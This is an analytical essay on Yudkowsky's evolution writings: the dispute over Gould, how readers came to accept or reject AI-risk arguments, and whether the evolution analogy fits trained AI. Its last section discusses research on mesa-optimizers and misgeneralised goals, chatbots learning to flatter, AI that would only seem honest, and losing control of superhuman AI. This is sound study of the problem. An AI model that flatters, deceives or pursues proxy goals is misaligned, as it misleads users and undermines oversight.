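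### The attack on Stephen Jay Gould

Some critics thought Yudkowsky repackaged known science without telling readers what scientists disagreed about. The best test of this criticism among the evolution posts is *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* (2007), which appeared two days after the speed-limit post and is not in the sequence or the book.

Gould was a Harvard palaeontologist and a popular essayist. In *Full House* (1996) he argued that life's apparent progress towards complexity is a statistical illusion. Suppose every lineage starts at the minimum level of complexity and is equally likely to gain or lose one unit in each period. A lineage at the minimum can only gain. After 100 periods the average lineage is about 8 units above the minimum, and after 10,000 periods about 80. The most complex lineages are much further out, although nothing has favoured complexity.

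Yudkowsky objected mainly that Gould was refuting a belief no serious biologist had held for thirty years. In 1966 George Williams had already argued that selection can maintain only a limited amount of information, and that all but the simplest organisms might have had roughly the same amount since perhaps the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago. According to Yudkowsky, Gould wrote as if Williams had never made this argument so that he could play the hero who brought order to a confused field. Yudkowsky called this "the moral equivalent of deliberate scientific fraud".

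Yudkowsky had support for his criticism of Gould. The biologist John Maynard Smith had written that the evolutionary biologists he talked to thought Gould's ideas too confused to bother with, and that Gould was giving the public a largely false picture of evolutionary theory. Tooby had named thirteen prominent critics of Gould. This is good evidence that many eminent people thought Gould misled his readers, but much weaker evidence that he did so on purpose. Yudkowsky allowed that Gould might have deceived himself, but said self-deception on that scale was morally no different from lying.

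The economist Barkley Rosser, who also argued with Yudkowsky about group selection, objected at length in the comments. He said Gould had cited Williams respectfully elsewhere and had admitted some of his own misstatements in a late book. He also credited Gould with punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly, which is now in the textbooks. And he pointed out that Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist, had a personal quarrel with Gould, since about half of the text Yudkowsky relied on concerned Gould's treatment of Tooby's work.

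Yudkowsky answered that he would read the relevant chapter when he could, but for now trusted Tooby more than Rosser. Another commenter defended him better, arguing that Gould could have been an important theorist and still have misrepresented his colleagues in his popular books, so much of what Rosser said was beside the point. That seems right about punctuated equilibrium, but it does not address the doubts about Tooby as a witness.

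Cody Moser reports in the magazine *Skeptic* that evolutionary psychologists and intelligence researchers tend to hold very negative views of Gould, while palaeontologists and specialists in the evolution of body form appreciate his contributions. Yudkowsky had learned his evolutionary psychology from Tooby and Cosmides, and he presented the view of Gould common in their field as the verdict of evolutionary biology "at large".

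Some of the science was also weaker than the posts' tone suggested. Yudkowsky dismissed Gould's random walk partly by arguing that complexity has an upper limit. He explained that limit with the same flawed reasoning he used in the speed-limit post. Another commenter pointed out that a limit on complexity would not limit progress, because engineers often improve a machine by removing parts.

Carl Shulman warned about this kind of writing within weeks of LessWrong's launch. In a remark quoted on the personal blog akkartik.name (2009), he said that students may revere teachers only because they meet them on subjects the teachers know better. He added that a well-written summary of a field can leave its readers ignorant. His post linked to Yudkowsky's post on Gould. The warning applies equally to Gould's admirers and to anyone who learned about Gould from Yudkowsky.

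Luke Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the Singularity Institute, partly defended the posts in *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*. He wrote that the posts on evolution mostly cover what any good textbook of evolutionary biology contains, and he connected "Thou Art Godshatter" to later work in neuroscience and neuroeconomics on how many separate things people value. He worried that because Yudkowsky cited so little, readers would think Yudkowsky's views stranger and more original than they were, and would struggle to find the academic work on the same subjects.

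Yudkowsky disliked the article because he thought it would make people believe that his philosophy was unoriginal too. He agreed that the biology was unoriginal, and said that the posts named their sources. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's habit of declaring hard questions settled was a bigger problem than a lack of citations. He complained that Yudkowsky had not engaged with any thinker who disagreed with him about free will. This criticism of the philosophy also fits the Gould post fairly well.

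Muehlhauser answered the suspicion that the biology was eccentric, but not the complaint about missing debate, because a writer can agree with the textbooks and still leave out everyone who disputes them. In the posts, Yudkowsky was mostly reliable when he repeated standard results, such as the chance that a useful gene will spread. He made mistakes when he calculated a new limit himself, when he retold Wade's beetle experiment, and probably when he took one side's opinion of Gould for the whole profession's.

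### Why the evolutionary framing lasted

The simplest explanation is that later posts depended on the early ones. Yudkowsky constantly linked to his earlier posts, so anyone who started with "Value is Fragile" soon came across his description of evolution as a "blind idiot god". The ebook plan supports this directly, since it gives frequent references to "Evolutionary Psychology" as a reason for adding it. But many links were only passing mentions, and the editors left out "Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism" even though the next post in the series built on it. Dependence also explains the book better than it explains the articles of 2020 and later, which didn't have to cite Yudkowsky.

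The editors' own answer was that evolution explains why people are biased. Selection favors accurate beliefs only when they lead to more offspring, so nobody should expect the brain to have evolved for accuracy. This argument evidently mattered a lot to the reader who gave up belief in the blank slate. Yet the twelve chapters say little about any particular bias. A chapter on the taste for sugar makes it easier to believe that brains are badly adapted to modern life, but it does not explain why people overrate their own abilities. Hanson tried to explain that in his posts on self-deception, which are not in the book. Moreover, most readers in the 2009 thread valued the advice on weighing evidence, which works just as well for someone who doesn't know how the biases arose.

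Many readers probably liked this material before they arrived. The blog's founders were transhumanists, "An Alien God" mocks religion throughout, and one commenter on the Gould post had grown up on Gould's books. *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), an academic book by Stanovich, had already started from Richard Dawkins's picture of people as survival machines for their genes and proposed that they use rational thinking to pursue their own interests instead. More recently, *Read the Sequences*, a post on the EA Forum, complained that newcomers who had joined through university groups often dismissed such writing as weird or unimportant. This would make sense if the posts appealed most to people with a certain background. But readers with that background would have welcomed Dawkins or Stanovich just as much, so it cannot explain why this community kept returning to Yudkowsky's versions. There is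 also no good way to tell which readers the posts persuaded and which already agreed.

Yudkowsky's images may partly explain why some posts became standard reading. "Godshatter" sums up a long argument in one word, and a 2022 post on AI used it in its title as if readers would know what it meant. The editors kept the chapter with the memorable word and dropped the drier one that explained the mechanism. But striking phrases were not enough. The Gould post is full of them, including the accusation that Gould "stole Williams's chaos", yet it remained a side issue. In September 2023 it turned up in two posts about whether it is fair to attack an author personally, which was not the use Yudkowsky intended. The post with the most links in the ebook count was about the second law of thermodynamics.

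The link lists suggest another reason, which applies to "Thou Art Godshatter" much more than to the rest. The post describes a process that selected for one thing and produced minds that want something else. When people began training powerful AI systems by rewarding some results and not others, that process became an obvious comparison to defend or attack. All twelve chapters survived up to 2015, which can be explained by how the posts depended on one another and by the decision to publish a book. The later use of this chapter is probably due more to the arrival of AI systems that it seemed to describe.

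## How readers came to accept or reject the AI-risk arguments

Overcoming Bias lost at least one regular commenter over AI before Yudkowsky began his evolution series. In August 2007, in a comment on an Econlib post (2007) about a talk by Hanson, Matthew C explained why he had stopped reading the blog. Another commenter, Hollerith, had told Yudkowsky that if his project succeeded, it would impose decisions on the entire future that were as irreversible as physical law. Matthew C wrote that he had last heard such "cultic messianic thinking" during a brief involvement with organized religion in his late teens. He thought Hanson was sincere, but that some of the blog's most prominent participants had no humility.

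Others doubted Matthew C's reasons. One noted that Hollerith was only a commenter, and another suspected that Matthew C was unhappy because the blog had dismissed his case for psychic powers. The second expected the Singularity Institute to fail, given the history of AI, but thought that once a self-improving superintelligence existed, nobody could undo it without its consent. Rosser, who would argue with Yudkowsky about group selection that November, called Yudkowsky "especially arrogant and biased", though clearly very smart. These readers had formed opinions of Yudkowsky and his project before the posts on biology appeared. Matthew C was also objecting to how people on the blog talked, which says little about whether they were right about AI.

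The reader who told Yudkowsky in December 2007 that he might have preferred a blog only about bias had a milder complaint, which was that he was tired of the subject, not that anything in the posts was wrong. A comment in the same thread, under *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, describes seeing Yudkowsky on television talking about the Singularity, the point at which AI smarter than people would transform the world. So at least some readers knew about his interest in AI while he was still writing about evolution, with examples such as foxes and the human taste for sugar.

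In October 2008, when Yudkowsky had already published most of his posts on artificial minds, a reader who blogged as nameandnature recommended Overcoming Bias to his friends, praising its clear writing and passion for reason. He thought the posts were worth reading even for people who found the ideas about AI silly. He could not decide whether they were silly, because his instinct that they were far-fetched might be a bias. He also thought he should be a little careful with Yudkowsky, because a friend had once told him that he tended to latch on to someone very clever and adopt that person's beliefs. The posts he listed as favourites were about examining one's own beliefs and not demonizing enemies, and none was about evolution.

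The AI researcher Ben Goertzel drew a different lesson from evolution in *In What Sense Is "Overcoming Bias" a Good Goal?* (2008). He argued that a brain has too little computing power to work everything out from first principles, so it needs built-in biases towards some kinds of answer. Evolution supplied biases that suit conditions on Earth, and without them people could not learn as much as they do in one lifetime. Goertzel agreed that people should correct the biases that get in the way where they can, but he thought wider experience might sometimes work better than formal reasoning. The essay does not discuss whether AI is dangerous. In 2010, Goertzel, who knew the Singularity Institute well from working with it, published another essay in which he called its central fear a "scary idea" and explained why he did not accept it.

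### The two-month ban on AI

Yudkowsky eventually agreed that he had written too much about AI. On 9 February 2009, in "...And Say No More Of It", he announced that LessWrong would open with a two-month ban on the subject. He explained that someone who writes about rationality to win support for a cause must not talk about the cause too much, or the writing will suffer. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, the ban lasted until the end of April and covered both the Singularity and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task. Members joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and gave the Singularity Institute a similar nickname.

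The ban did not cover evolution. In the week of the announcement, Yudkowsky published his two posts on cynicism in evolutionary psychology and the one on grief for imagined children. Someone who discovered him that spring would therefore have first read his writing on evolution as part of a discussion of human reasoning. Regular readers of Overcoming Bias had been reading it since November 2007 and had seen him apply it to AI from June 2008.

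This order resembles the one Hanson recommended in the talk that Econlib discussed. He argued that people who disagree with a cause are right more often than its supporters think, so anyone drawn to a cause should work on bias first. A newcomer to LessWrong had two months to form an opinion of Yudkowsky as a teacher of reasoning before arguing with him about AI. That could have helped the newcomer judge the AI argument well, or made the argument easier to accept on trust.

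The ban on discussing AI probably had a limited effect on what people read. It applied to new discussion, and anyone could read the old posts on AI once LessWrong had imported them. People who arrived after April 2009 joined a site that allowed the subject again.

### What readers said they had learned

In late February 2009 Yudkowsky invited readers, in two threads, to describe how the posts had affected them. Here, a reply counts towards evolution if it mentions evolution, evolutionary psychology or a post from the evolution series, and towards AI if it mentions AI, the Singularity or the Singularity Institute. Both counts are approximate, and both threads include replies written years later.

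| Thread | Replies | Evolution | AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Most Important Thing You Learned | about 58 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story | about 110 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The one person who mentioned both evolution and AI, in a late reply to *The Most Important Thing You Learned*, recalled an essay by Yudkowsky on the power of intelligence. In it, Yudkowsky argued that a million years ago nobody would have expected soft creatures without claws or armour to rule the planet, and that evolution had too little time to give them better bodies. They succeeded because of their brains, which later produced nuclear weapons. This is an argument that intelligence is powerful, but it does not show that a machine would have the wrong goals. The other reader who mentioned AI concluded from several posts that a little information can be very useful, and so became more willing to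 believe that an AI could improve rapidly.

Two more readers named posts that Yudkowsky had written for his argument about AI but took other lessons from them. One learned from "Surprised by Brains" that a cautious estimate is not automatically better. The other cited "Detached Lever Fallacy", together with "Thou Art Godshatter", for the idea that human psychology is more intricate than it looks.

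In *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, Yudkowsky asked what had first made people want to be rational and, if it was Overcoming Bias, which post. Most replies are about childhood, school or religion. One commenter was surprised that so many people had answered a question about rationality by explaining how they lost their faith. Two replies mention evolution, but neither is about Yudkowsky's posts. One commenter knew about evolution as a small child because he wanted to be a palaeontologist, and the other still found Darwin's theory inconclusive.

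The four replies about AI are more informative. One reader wrote that an interest in economics, probability and the Singularity had led them to Overcoming Bias. Another came to the blog through Yudkowsky's writing on what he called "the Thing Not To Be Named", a subject the reader had found through futurist websites. A third dated his most systematic progress from when he began thinking about AI, and the fourth had spent time at the Singularity Institute after reading LessWrong. At least two of the four, then, were interested in AI before they found the blog.

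The low counts for AI are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ban discouraged people from mentioning it. Yudkowsky moved the origin thread to LessWrong on 27 February, while the ban was still in force, so it affected the early replies. The other thread was meant to help plan a book on rationality, so readers may have left out AI even if it mattered to them. These reasons do not explain why so few people mentioned evolution, which was not a banned topic.

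The origin thread shows that the posts could change someone's mind. In one reply to *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, an economics student who had grown up in a strict church listed the posts that led him to give up Christianity and explained what each contributed. "The Bottom Line" taught him not to start from a conclusion and then look for reasons. Others gave him a theory of evidence, which he applied to what his church had told him about miracles and the age of the Earth. No reply in either thread gives a comparable account of how the evolution posts led someone to worry about AI.

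Hanson asked people in the thread whether they had changed their minds suddenly. He wrote that relevant evidence usually arrives gradually, so a sudden conversion looks more like joining a social group. Yudkowsky thought this too cynical. He answered that one insight can change how a person understands a lot of old information, and that he had not joined anything when his own views changed sharply in 2003. Another commenter suggested that people may reasonably abandon a belief quickly, because one good counterexample can be enough, but should be slower to adopt a replacement.

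### What the surveys measured

Scott Alexander ran LessWrong's first survey in the spring of 2009 and reported it in *Survey Results*. The 166 respondents had spent an average of 13.6 months in the community, so a typical one had arrived in early 2008, after the evolution series but before the main posts on AI. Alexander roughly estimated that they had read about half of Overcoming Bias, and slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than of Hanson's.

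Of the 114 respondents with an opinion on the Singularity, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's. The choice was mainly about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to become very powerful quickly, while Hanson expected a more gradual change, spread across many competitors. The split is a poor measure of how worried respondents were, because someone could agree with Yudkowsky that one AI would quickly become very powerful and still expect it to be friendly.

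People who had read more of the two authors' work and spent longer in the community were also more likely to believe in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Alexander noted that the blog had defended both ideas particularly well. He also warned that he had tested a couple of hundred correlations. At the 5 per cent level he used, 200 tests would produce about ten "significant" results by chance.

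The next survey asked about AI risk more directly. *2011 Survey Results* covers 1,090 people, of whom 302 (27.7 per cent) had been there since the Overcoming Bias days. When asked to choose among possible catastrophes, 17.8 per cent picked an engineered pandemic, 16.5 per cent unfriendly AI and 13.9 per cent nuclear war. Alexander called these the "most feared" risks, while a commenter who analysed the data referred to the most likely risk. These are different measures, since someone might think a pandemic more likely and still worry more about AI.

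The same survey shows that many people who had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences did not rank AI above other dangers. About 420 respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, but only 180 of all the respondents chose unfriendly AI. Even if all 180 were among those 420 readers, at least 240 of the readers, or 57 per cent, did not put AI first. By the same reasoning, at least 122 of the 302 respondents who had been around since Overcoming Bias did not put it first either. They may still have taken AI seriously.

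Keen readers were nevertheless more worried than others. The commenter measured people's ties to the community by combining how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been in the community and how many votes their comments had received. Among 822 respondents, those with stronger ties were more likely to choose unfriendly AI, expected the Singularity sooner and thought a catastrophe before 2100 more likely. Each result was significant at the 1 per cent level, though the commenter did not say how large the differences were. The results remained when he left out time in the community, so readers who had stayed on from the old blog cannot account for all of them.

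This pattern would appear if the Sequences made people worry about AI, but also if worried people were more willing to read hundreds of posts, or if members voted for comments they agreed with. Nor does reading the Sequences necessarily mean reading the posts on evolution. *What I've learned from Less Wrong* describes enormous benefit from eight months with the core sequences, despite irritation with many people on the site. The core sequences did not include the group on evolution, so a reader could finish them without opening it.

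Later surveys are less informative about the original audience. *2012 Survey Results* reports 1,195 responses, and the total reached 3,083 in 2016 before falling to 61 in 2020. *2022 Survey Results* covers 186 people, and 72 per cent of those who answered a question about earlier LessWrong surveys had never taken one. Screwtape (2024) reports in *2023 Survey Results* that the next survey drew 558 responses while its organizer experimented with advertising it in different places. Respondents to all these surveys chose to take part, and readers who had left in disgust, as Matthew C did in 2007, were unlikely to respond.

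### People who changed their minds and people who did not

Yudkowsky changed his own mind long before the blog began. In an EA Forum comment collected in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he says he realized in 2001 that alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people want, might be necessary. He told his institute's main financial supporter, who had been funding it on a different premise. That same year he published his argument about the AI that gets punched in the nose, so evolution was already part of his thinking.

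Carl Shulman took part in the blog's discussions and by 2009 was writing papers on machine ethics at the Singularity Institute. The book that collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate about how fast AI would improve includes two of his posts, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" and "'Evicting' Brain Emulations". Both are about software copies of human brains, which Hanson expected to arrive before other advanced AI. Shulman clearly knew the subject well when he wrote them in late 2008, but he does not explain in them how he came to care about it. His 2009 warning about revering teachers suggests that he did not simply defer to Yudkowsky.

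Luke Muehlhauser, a pastor's son who lost his faith, started a blog called Common Sense Atheism. In the 2011 survey, more respondents had come to LessWrong through it than through any other blog. After Muehlhauser found LessWrong, he read a 1965 paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good had argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines. Muehlhauser said he was struck by this argument, which does not depend on evolutionary biology. He wrote that it followed from things he already believed, although he had never noticed it. He joined the Singularity Institute in 2011 and was running it by the end of the year.

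Nate Soares, who later ran the same institute, published his account on LessWrong in 2014. He had wanted to save the world since he was a teenager and had spent years thinking about how to reform its institutions. After reading the Sequences, he decided that AI was the more urgent problem. His case is better evidence of persuasion than Shulman's because he had been pursuing something else. But unlike many readers, he was already looking for the most important problem to work on.

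Scott Aaronson, who had discussed the 25-megabyte ceiling with Yudkowsky in 2007, remained unconvinced that he should worry about the Singularity. In his 2008 essay *The Singularity Is Far*, he asked whether anyone before 1950 had made predictions about the twenty-first century that did not now seem mostly quaint. He also thought that others were already making most of the worthwhile points about the subject well. He did not object to a few people devoting their lives to it, just as some people should perhaps worry about asteroids, and thought their doing so left everyone else freer to ignore it.

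Aaronson did eventually work on AI safety, starting at OpenAI in 2022. By then language models could write fluent prose, and he could see technical problems that a theorist might make progress on. In 2008 he had lacked both a reason to think the problem was near and a way to help, and the evolution posts provided neither.

At a conference in New York, a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) heard Yudkowsky connect human error to the danger of extinction. Yudkowsky said that people find a story more plausible when it has more details, although each detail makes it less probable, and that they have trouble imagining an event that nobody remembers. He concluded that a nation is crazy if it spends millions on football and very little on threats to its existence. The reporter objected that people disagree about which threats are real, and that deciding what to spend on them is a question of values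 and politics. He also saw nothing wrong with spending on football, because people who spent everything on survival would forget what they were living for.

The first objection is the strongest, because a list of common errors does not show which dangers people are underestimating. The same errors could lead someone to exaggerate a danger. Each specific step added to a forecast of disaster also makes it seem more plausible while lowering its probability. The reporter found Yudkowsky condescending, and a commenter who had read his writing for years was inclined to believe it.

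### Persuasion, earlier interest and trust

There are three main explanations for why so many readers accepted the AI-risk argument. The evolution posts may have persuaded them, the blog may have attracted people who already cared about AI, or readers who trusted Yudkowsky on other subjects may have followed him on this one. Each could be true of different readers, and they predict some of the same things, such as keen readers worrying more than casual ones.

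If the evolution posts persuaded readers, people who read them should be more worried about AI than equally keen readers who skipped them. The surveys cannot test this, because they recorded how much of the Sequences people had read but not which parts. One respondent in 2011 suggested asking what people had changed their minds about after reading the Sequences. That would have helped, especially with a follow-up about which posts were responsible. Among the personal accounts, Muehlhauser credited a different argument, and Aaronson engaged with the biology without becoming worried.

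Earlier interest is easier to establish because it depends on dates. Two readers in the origin thread came to the blog through an interest in AI. In the other thread, one reader had been reading Yudkowsky for nearly ten years. Another had read his chapter on bias and global catastrophes shortly before finding Overcoming Bias, and had learned from it that accurate beliefs really mattered. The blog's transhumanist founders would also have attracted other transhumanists. But these are a handful of examples among well over a hundred replies, and earlier interest does not explain people like Soares.

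Some readers trusted Yudkowsky a great deal. One was embarrassed by his admiration for him and worried about becoming a "fanboy", and another felt almost no disagreement with anything he wrote. In 2011, 18 per cent of survey respondents had found LessWrong through his Harry Potter fan fiction, so they had reason to like him as an author before they read any argument about AI. Trust in him could also explain the link in 2009 between heavy reading and belief in many worlds, since quantum mechanics has nothing to do with evolution. However, Yudkowsky had argued for many worlds at length, and his arguments may have convinced people.

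Cryonics is a better test of deference because Yudkowsky strongly favoured it. If readers merely copied his opinions, the keenest readers should have been the most confident that it would work. In 2011 they were more likely than other respondents to have signed up for it or to be considering it, but they gave it a lower chance of success. They may have accepted his reasoning that a small chance of a much longer life is worth paying for, but estimated that chance for themselves. That does not look like simple deference, although he may still have influenced which questions they thought worth asking.

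Recent histories of the community pay more attention to its culture than to its ideas about biology. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* treats rationalist writing as a literary genre with a large influence in Silicon Valley and traces its origin to the comments section of Overcoming Bias. In a 2025 essay for the same magazine, Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, asked why several small groups on its fringes had become something like cults. Brennan thought that the Sequences implicitly promise readers that they can learn to think much better than other people and help decide humanity's future. Something similar had repelled Matthew C in 2007, but it may have attracted others, whether or not the argument about AI convinced them.

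On this evidence, earlier interest and a general respect for Yudkowsky's reasoning probably mattered more to the first readers than the evolution posts did. The evidence for earlier interest is stronger, because it comes from people's own accounts of what came first, whereas respect for an author is hard to separate from agreement with his arguments. The posts may still have helped people who were already curious to understand why an AI might have strange goals. The old comment threads, which include names and dates, could provide a better test. A researcher could find everyone whose first comment was on a post about bias, note when each began to argue for or against the danger of AI, and check whether those who had joined the discussions of evolution in November 2007 were more likely to become worried about AI.

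## Whether the evolutionary argument holds for trained AI systems

*Thou Art Godshatter* explained why people want so many different things, but made no claim about AI. In his 2008 writing on AI, Yudkowsky worried mostly that programmers would choose the wrong goal, such as producing smiles. Later writers used the same biology to argue that even if developers reward exactly the right thing, an AI may come to want something else.

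Developers now train AI systems instead of writing goals into them by hand. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They score its output and change every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. They repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. Developers choose how to score the output, but nobody directly chooses the finished network's goals, if it has any.

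### How the claim changed

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known version of the argument for trained systems. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that itself searches for plans and picks those that serve some objective, and asked whether that objective would match the score used in training. They illustrated the problem with human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced brains that make plans, including plans to have no children. The idea was older than the paper, and their term replaced an earlier one, "optimization daemons", that came from discussions of humans and evolution. The paper does not rely heavily on the comparison with evolution, which a footnote calls "an evocative analogy" that would not survive intense scrutiny.

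The main argument of *Risks from Learned Optimization* treats training as a search for the parameters *θ* that maximize *O*<sub>base</sub>(*π*<sub>*θ*</sub>), where *O*<sub>base</sub> is the score and *π*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the network's behaviour. If the network is a perfect planner, its behaviour is whatever best serves its own objective, *O*<sub>mesa</sub>. That objective affects the score only through behaviour, so two networks that behave alike in training score alike, even if their objectives differ.

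Suppose developers train a network on 1,000 mazes, each with one red door, and give it a point for each door it reaches. A network that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would both score 1,000. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the second network would go to the chair. This is worse than simple confusion because the network is still skilled at finding its way around.

Yudkowsky had said in 2007 that evolved rewards save work by serving as substitute goals, and Hubinger and colleagues also applied this idea to networks. A child who feels pain, for example, does not have to calculate that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

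They presented all this as a possibility. Yudkowsky was much more confident in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". He wrote that training on an exact and simple score does not produce a mind that pursues that score, and that this is what happened "in the only case we know about", meaning human evolution.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think building superhuman AI would by default mean losing control of it. In an online supplement to the book, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they compare AIs to squirrels, which hoard nuts because they have an urge to, not because they are planning for winter. They expect gradient descent to instill whatever urges improve the score soonest.

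Their main present-day example is flattery. The training data, they write, fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well, and chatbots seem to have learned the second. But if people's ratings reward flattery, a chatbot that flatters has learned what it was trained to do, and the fault is in the ratings. People who use contraception show the opposite failure, because they don't pursue the reproduction that evolution selected for. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats the two failures separately, and warns of an AI whose motives fit its reward so closely that it exploits every error in that reward. Flattery is therefore good evidence that training can go wrong, but not that it goes wrong in the way evolution did.

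### The comparison, part by part

| Evolution | AI training | Where they match | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Both keep whatever improves results, however it works | Selection sorts random variations, while gradient descent calculates a useful change to each parameter |
| Genes | Parameters | Both store what the process has built up | Genes build a brain that then learns, while parameters directly determine what the network does |
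| Genetic fitness | Training score | Both depend on results and not on motives | Nobody chose fitness, while developers choose the score and can revise it |
| Human desires | Learned goals | Both may suit old conditions and fail in new ones | People plainly have lasting desires, while an AI's aims may vary with the situation |

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution selects for particular traits, which might be thick fur on a cold island or long legs in a dry valley, and never for fitness as such. Fitness measures how strongly evolution selects for those traits. If so, fitness is less like a score than it seems, and people who do not care about it have not failed to learn what evolution selected for. This is a good correction to the usual wording, but it does not affect the maze example, in which the developers rewarded one thing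 throughout and could still get a network that pursued another.

The match between desires and learned goals is also uncertain. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that "goal" can mean either an animal's lasting drives or a program's narrow, temporary target. Hubinger and colleagues had partly allowed for this by limiting their argument to networks that plan towards an objective.

### Pope's objection

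Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that the difference between genes and parameters makes evolution a bad comparison for AI training. Evolution never adjusted anyone's values directly. It adjusted genes, which set up the brain's way of learning and its system of rewards, and each person then acquired values from experience. Gradient descent adjusts the network that does the thinking, so Pope thinks a better comparison is with one person growing up. There are also billions of people to study, while humans evolved only once. Pope gave about 60 per cent of the weight to evidence from human learning and 4 per cent to evolution, though he later shifted much of that weight to experiments on AI.

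He also explained why humans did not evolve to value inclusive genetic fitness at all. No ancestral human had the concept, so nobody could value it, and selection cannot favour a trait that nobody has. People could learn to value food because they could recognize it. An AI trained on human writing does have concepts of kindness and honesty, which its training could turn into goals.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that each person's brain learns from scratch. On this view, a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are the results of two training runs in different surroundings, and evolution did not "train" people in the ancestral environment and then "deploy" them in the modern one. This seems right about tastes that people acquire as children. It works less well for contraception, since many women who took the pill in the 1960s had grown up before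 it existed.

James Payor answered Pope in the comments on Soares's post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He pointed out that gradient descent cannot isolate an AI's values and correct them. It makes small changes that improve the results, whatever their effect on the AI's internal workings, and he expected these changes to build up into a mess much as evolution's did. He also thought that ancestral humans had ideas close to fitness, such as the number of their descendants or the power of their family. Pope replied that people are indeed more likely to value those things than fitness itself, and that his theory predicts this.

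Pope's explanation of why humans do not pursue fitness is the better one, and it gives a reason to expect training to do better than evolution did. But a network's having a concept does not ensure that training will attach a goal to it. For example, the network in the maze might have a concept of a door and still go to the red chair.

People had also used evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour does not keep up. Pope traced the human leap to culture. A brain that makes two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which the genes change once. Before culture, nearly all of that learning died with the learner. If culture saves even one part in 10,000, knowledge builds up roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers do not lose learning on that scale, so they could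 not get a comparable leap by starting to save it, although Pope allowed that AIs doing AI research could cause a rapid one. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one event in human history does not make evolution useless as evidence. That is true, but the human leap is weak evidence about AI if AI development lacks what caused it.

### Shard theory

Pope and another researcher, Alex Turner, later treated human learning as a reason for hope. According to the interview podcast AXRP (2023), their shard theory focuses on what AI training shares with learning within a human lifetime. A "shard" is a learned motive that grows stronger when the thoughts behind it lead to reward. A child who enjoys lollipops comes to value lollipops, not the brain activity that made them enjoyable.

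People are therefore misaligned by the standard of their own reward systems. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone in their family, because they learned to love their family through an imperfect process of reward. This is the idea behind the title of an early post, *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values*. Pope also argues that such values can survive a large increase in power, since someone who loves dogs would be very unlikely to wipe them out if he could control the future.

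One commenter on the early post feared that similar pressures could produce many different sets of values that might do equally well in training, and that a world arranged to suit one set could be terrible by the standards of another. A defender answered that the plan was to understand how people form values and reproduce the important part of that process in an AI, and that nobody proposed to rerun evolution and hope for the best.

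Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would work, and in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they support their view with the difference between genes and parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so evolution had little room for detailed instructions. Our ancestors also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe. A simple solution was for people to really care about honesty. Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. Gradient descent could therefore store many separate rules about when to seem honest.

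They add that selection among human ancestors could yield only "a handful" of bits per generation, close to the limit that commenters had refuted in 2007. The size of the genome supports their point without this claim. But they give no evidence that a network with more room is less honest, and they concede that gradient descent also somewhat favors simple solutions. They also say that biologists do not yet know exactly why humans evolved to be friends, so it is hard to be sure which differences matter.

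Shard theory makes it plausible that an AI could come to care about something other than its score, and that this could be good, but it does not show that the AI would care about people. Human learning has also produced people who did terrible things once they had power, as Yudkowsky stressed in 2008.

### Whether humans really failed evolution's test

Other critics deny that anything went wrong. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that, measured by copies of genes, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape. If intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, there might be ruins left by clever species that died out, and nobody has found any. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Grace takes the broader view that natural selection favours whatever continues to exist. She thinks humanity has a fair chance of lasting a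 very long time and spreading among the stars.

Commenters on both essays replied, as Yudkowsky had in "Evolving to Extinction", that selection favours genes that outdo their rivals, even if the species then dies out. One commenter said Grace's view was group selection under a new name.

In the comments on Soares's post, Shoshannah Tekofsky wrote that she knew people who made every major decision with the number and quality of their children in mind, and that contraception now gives an advantage to people who want children for their own sake. Ben Pace replied that a woman who cared only about spreading her genes could have her eggs removed and pay other women to bear thousands of her children. Tekofsky thought the public reaction might defeat such a plan. She later marked her longer essay on the subject as deprecated and said the discussion had helped her see that people were using different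 definitions of "optimizer".

The critics of these essays are right about biology. Human genes have done well even though people do not care about them, partly because most things people want, including food, sex and family life, still involve bodies that carry those genes. "Failure" is too strong a word for what has happened to human genes so far. But an AI's substitute for human welfare might not involve people at all, and in that case the success of human genes would be little comfort.

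### Selection among AI systems

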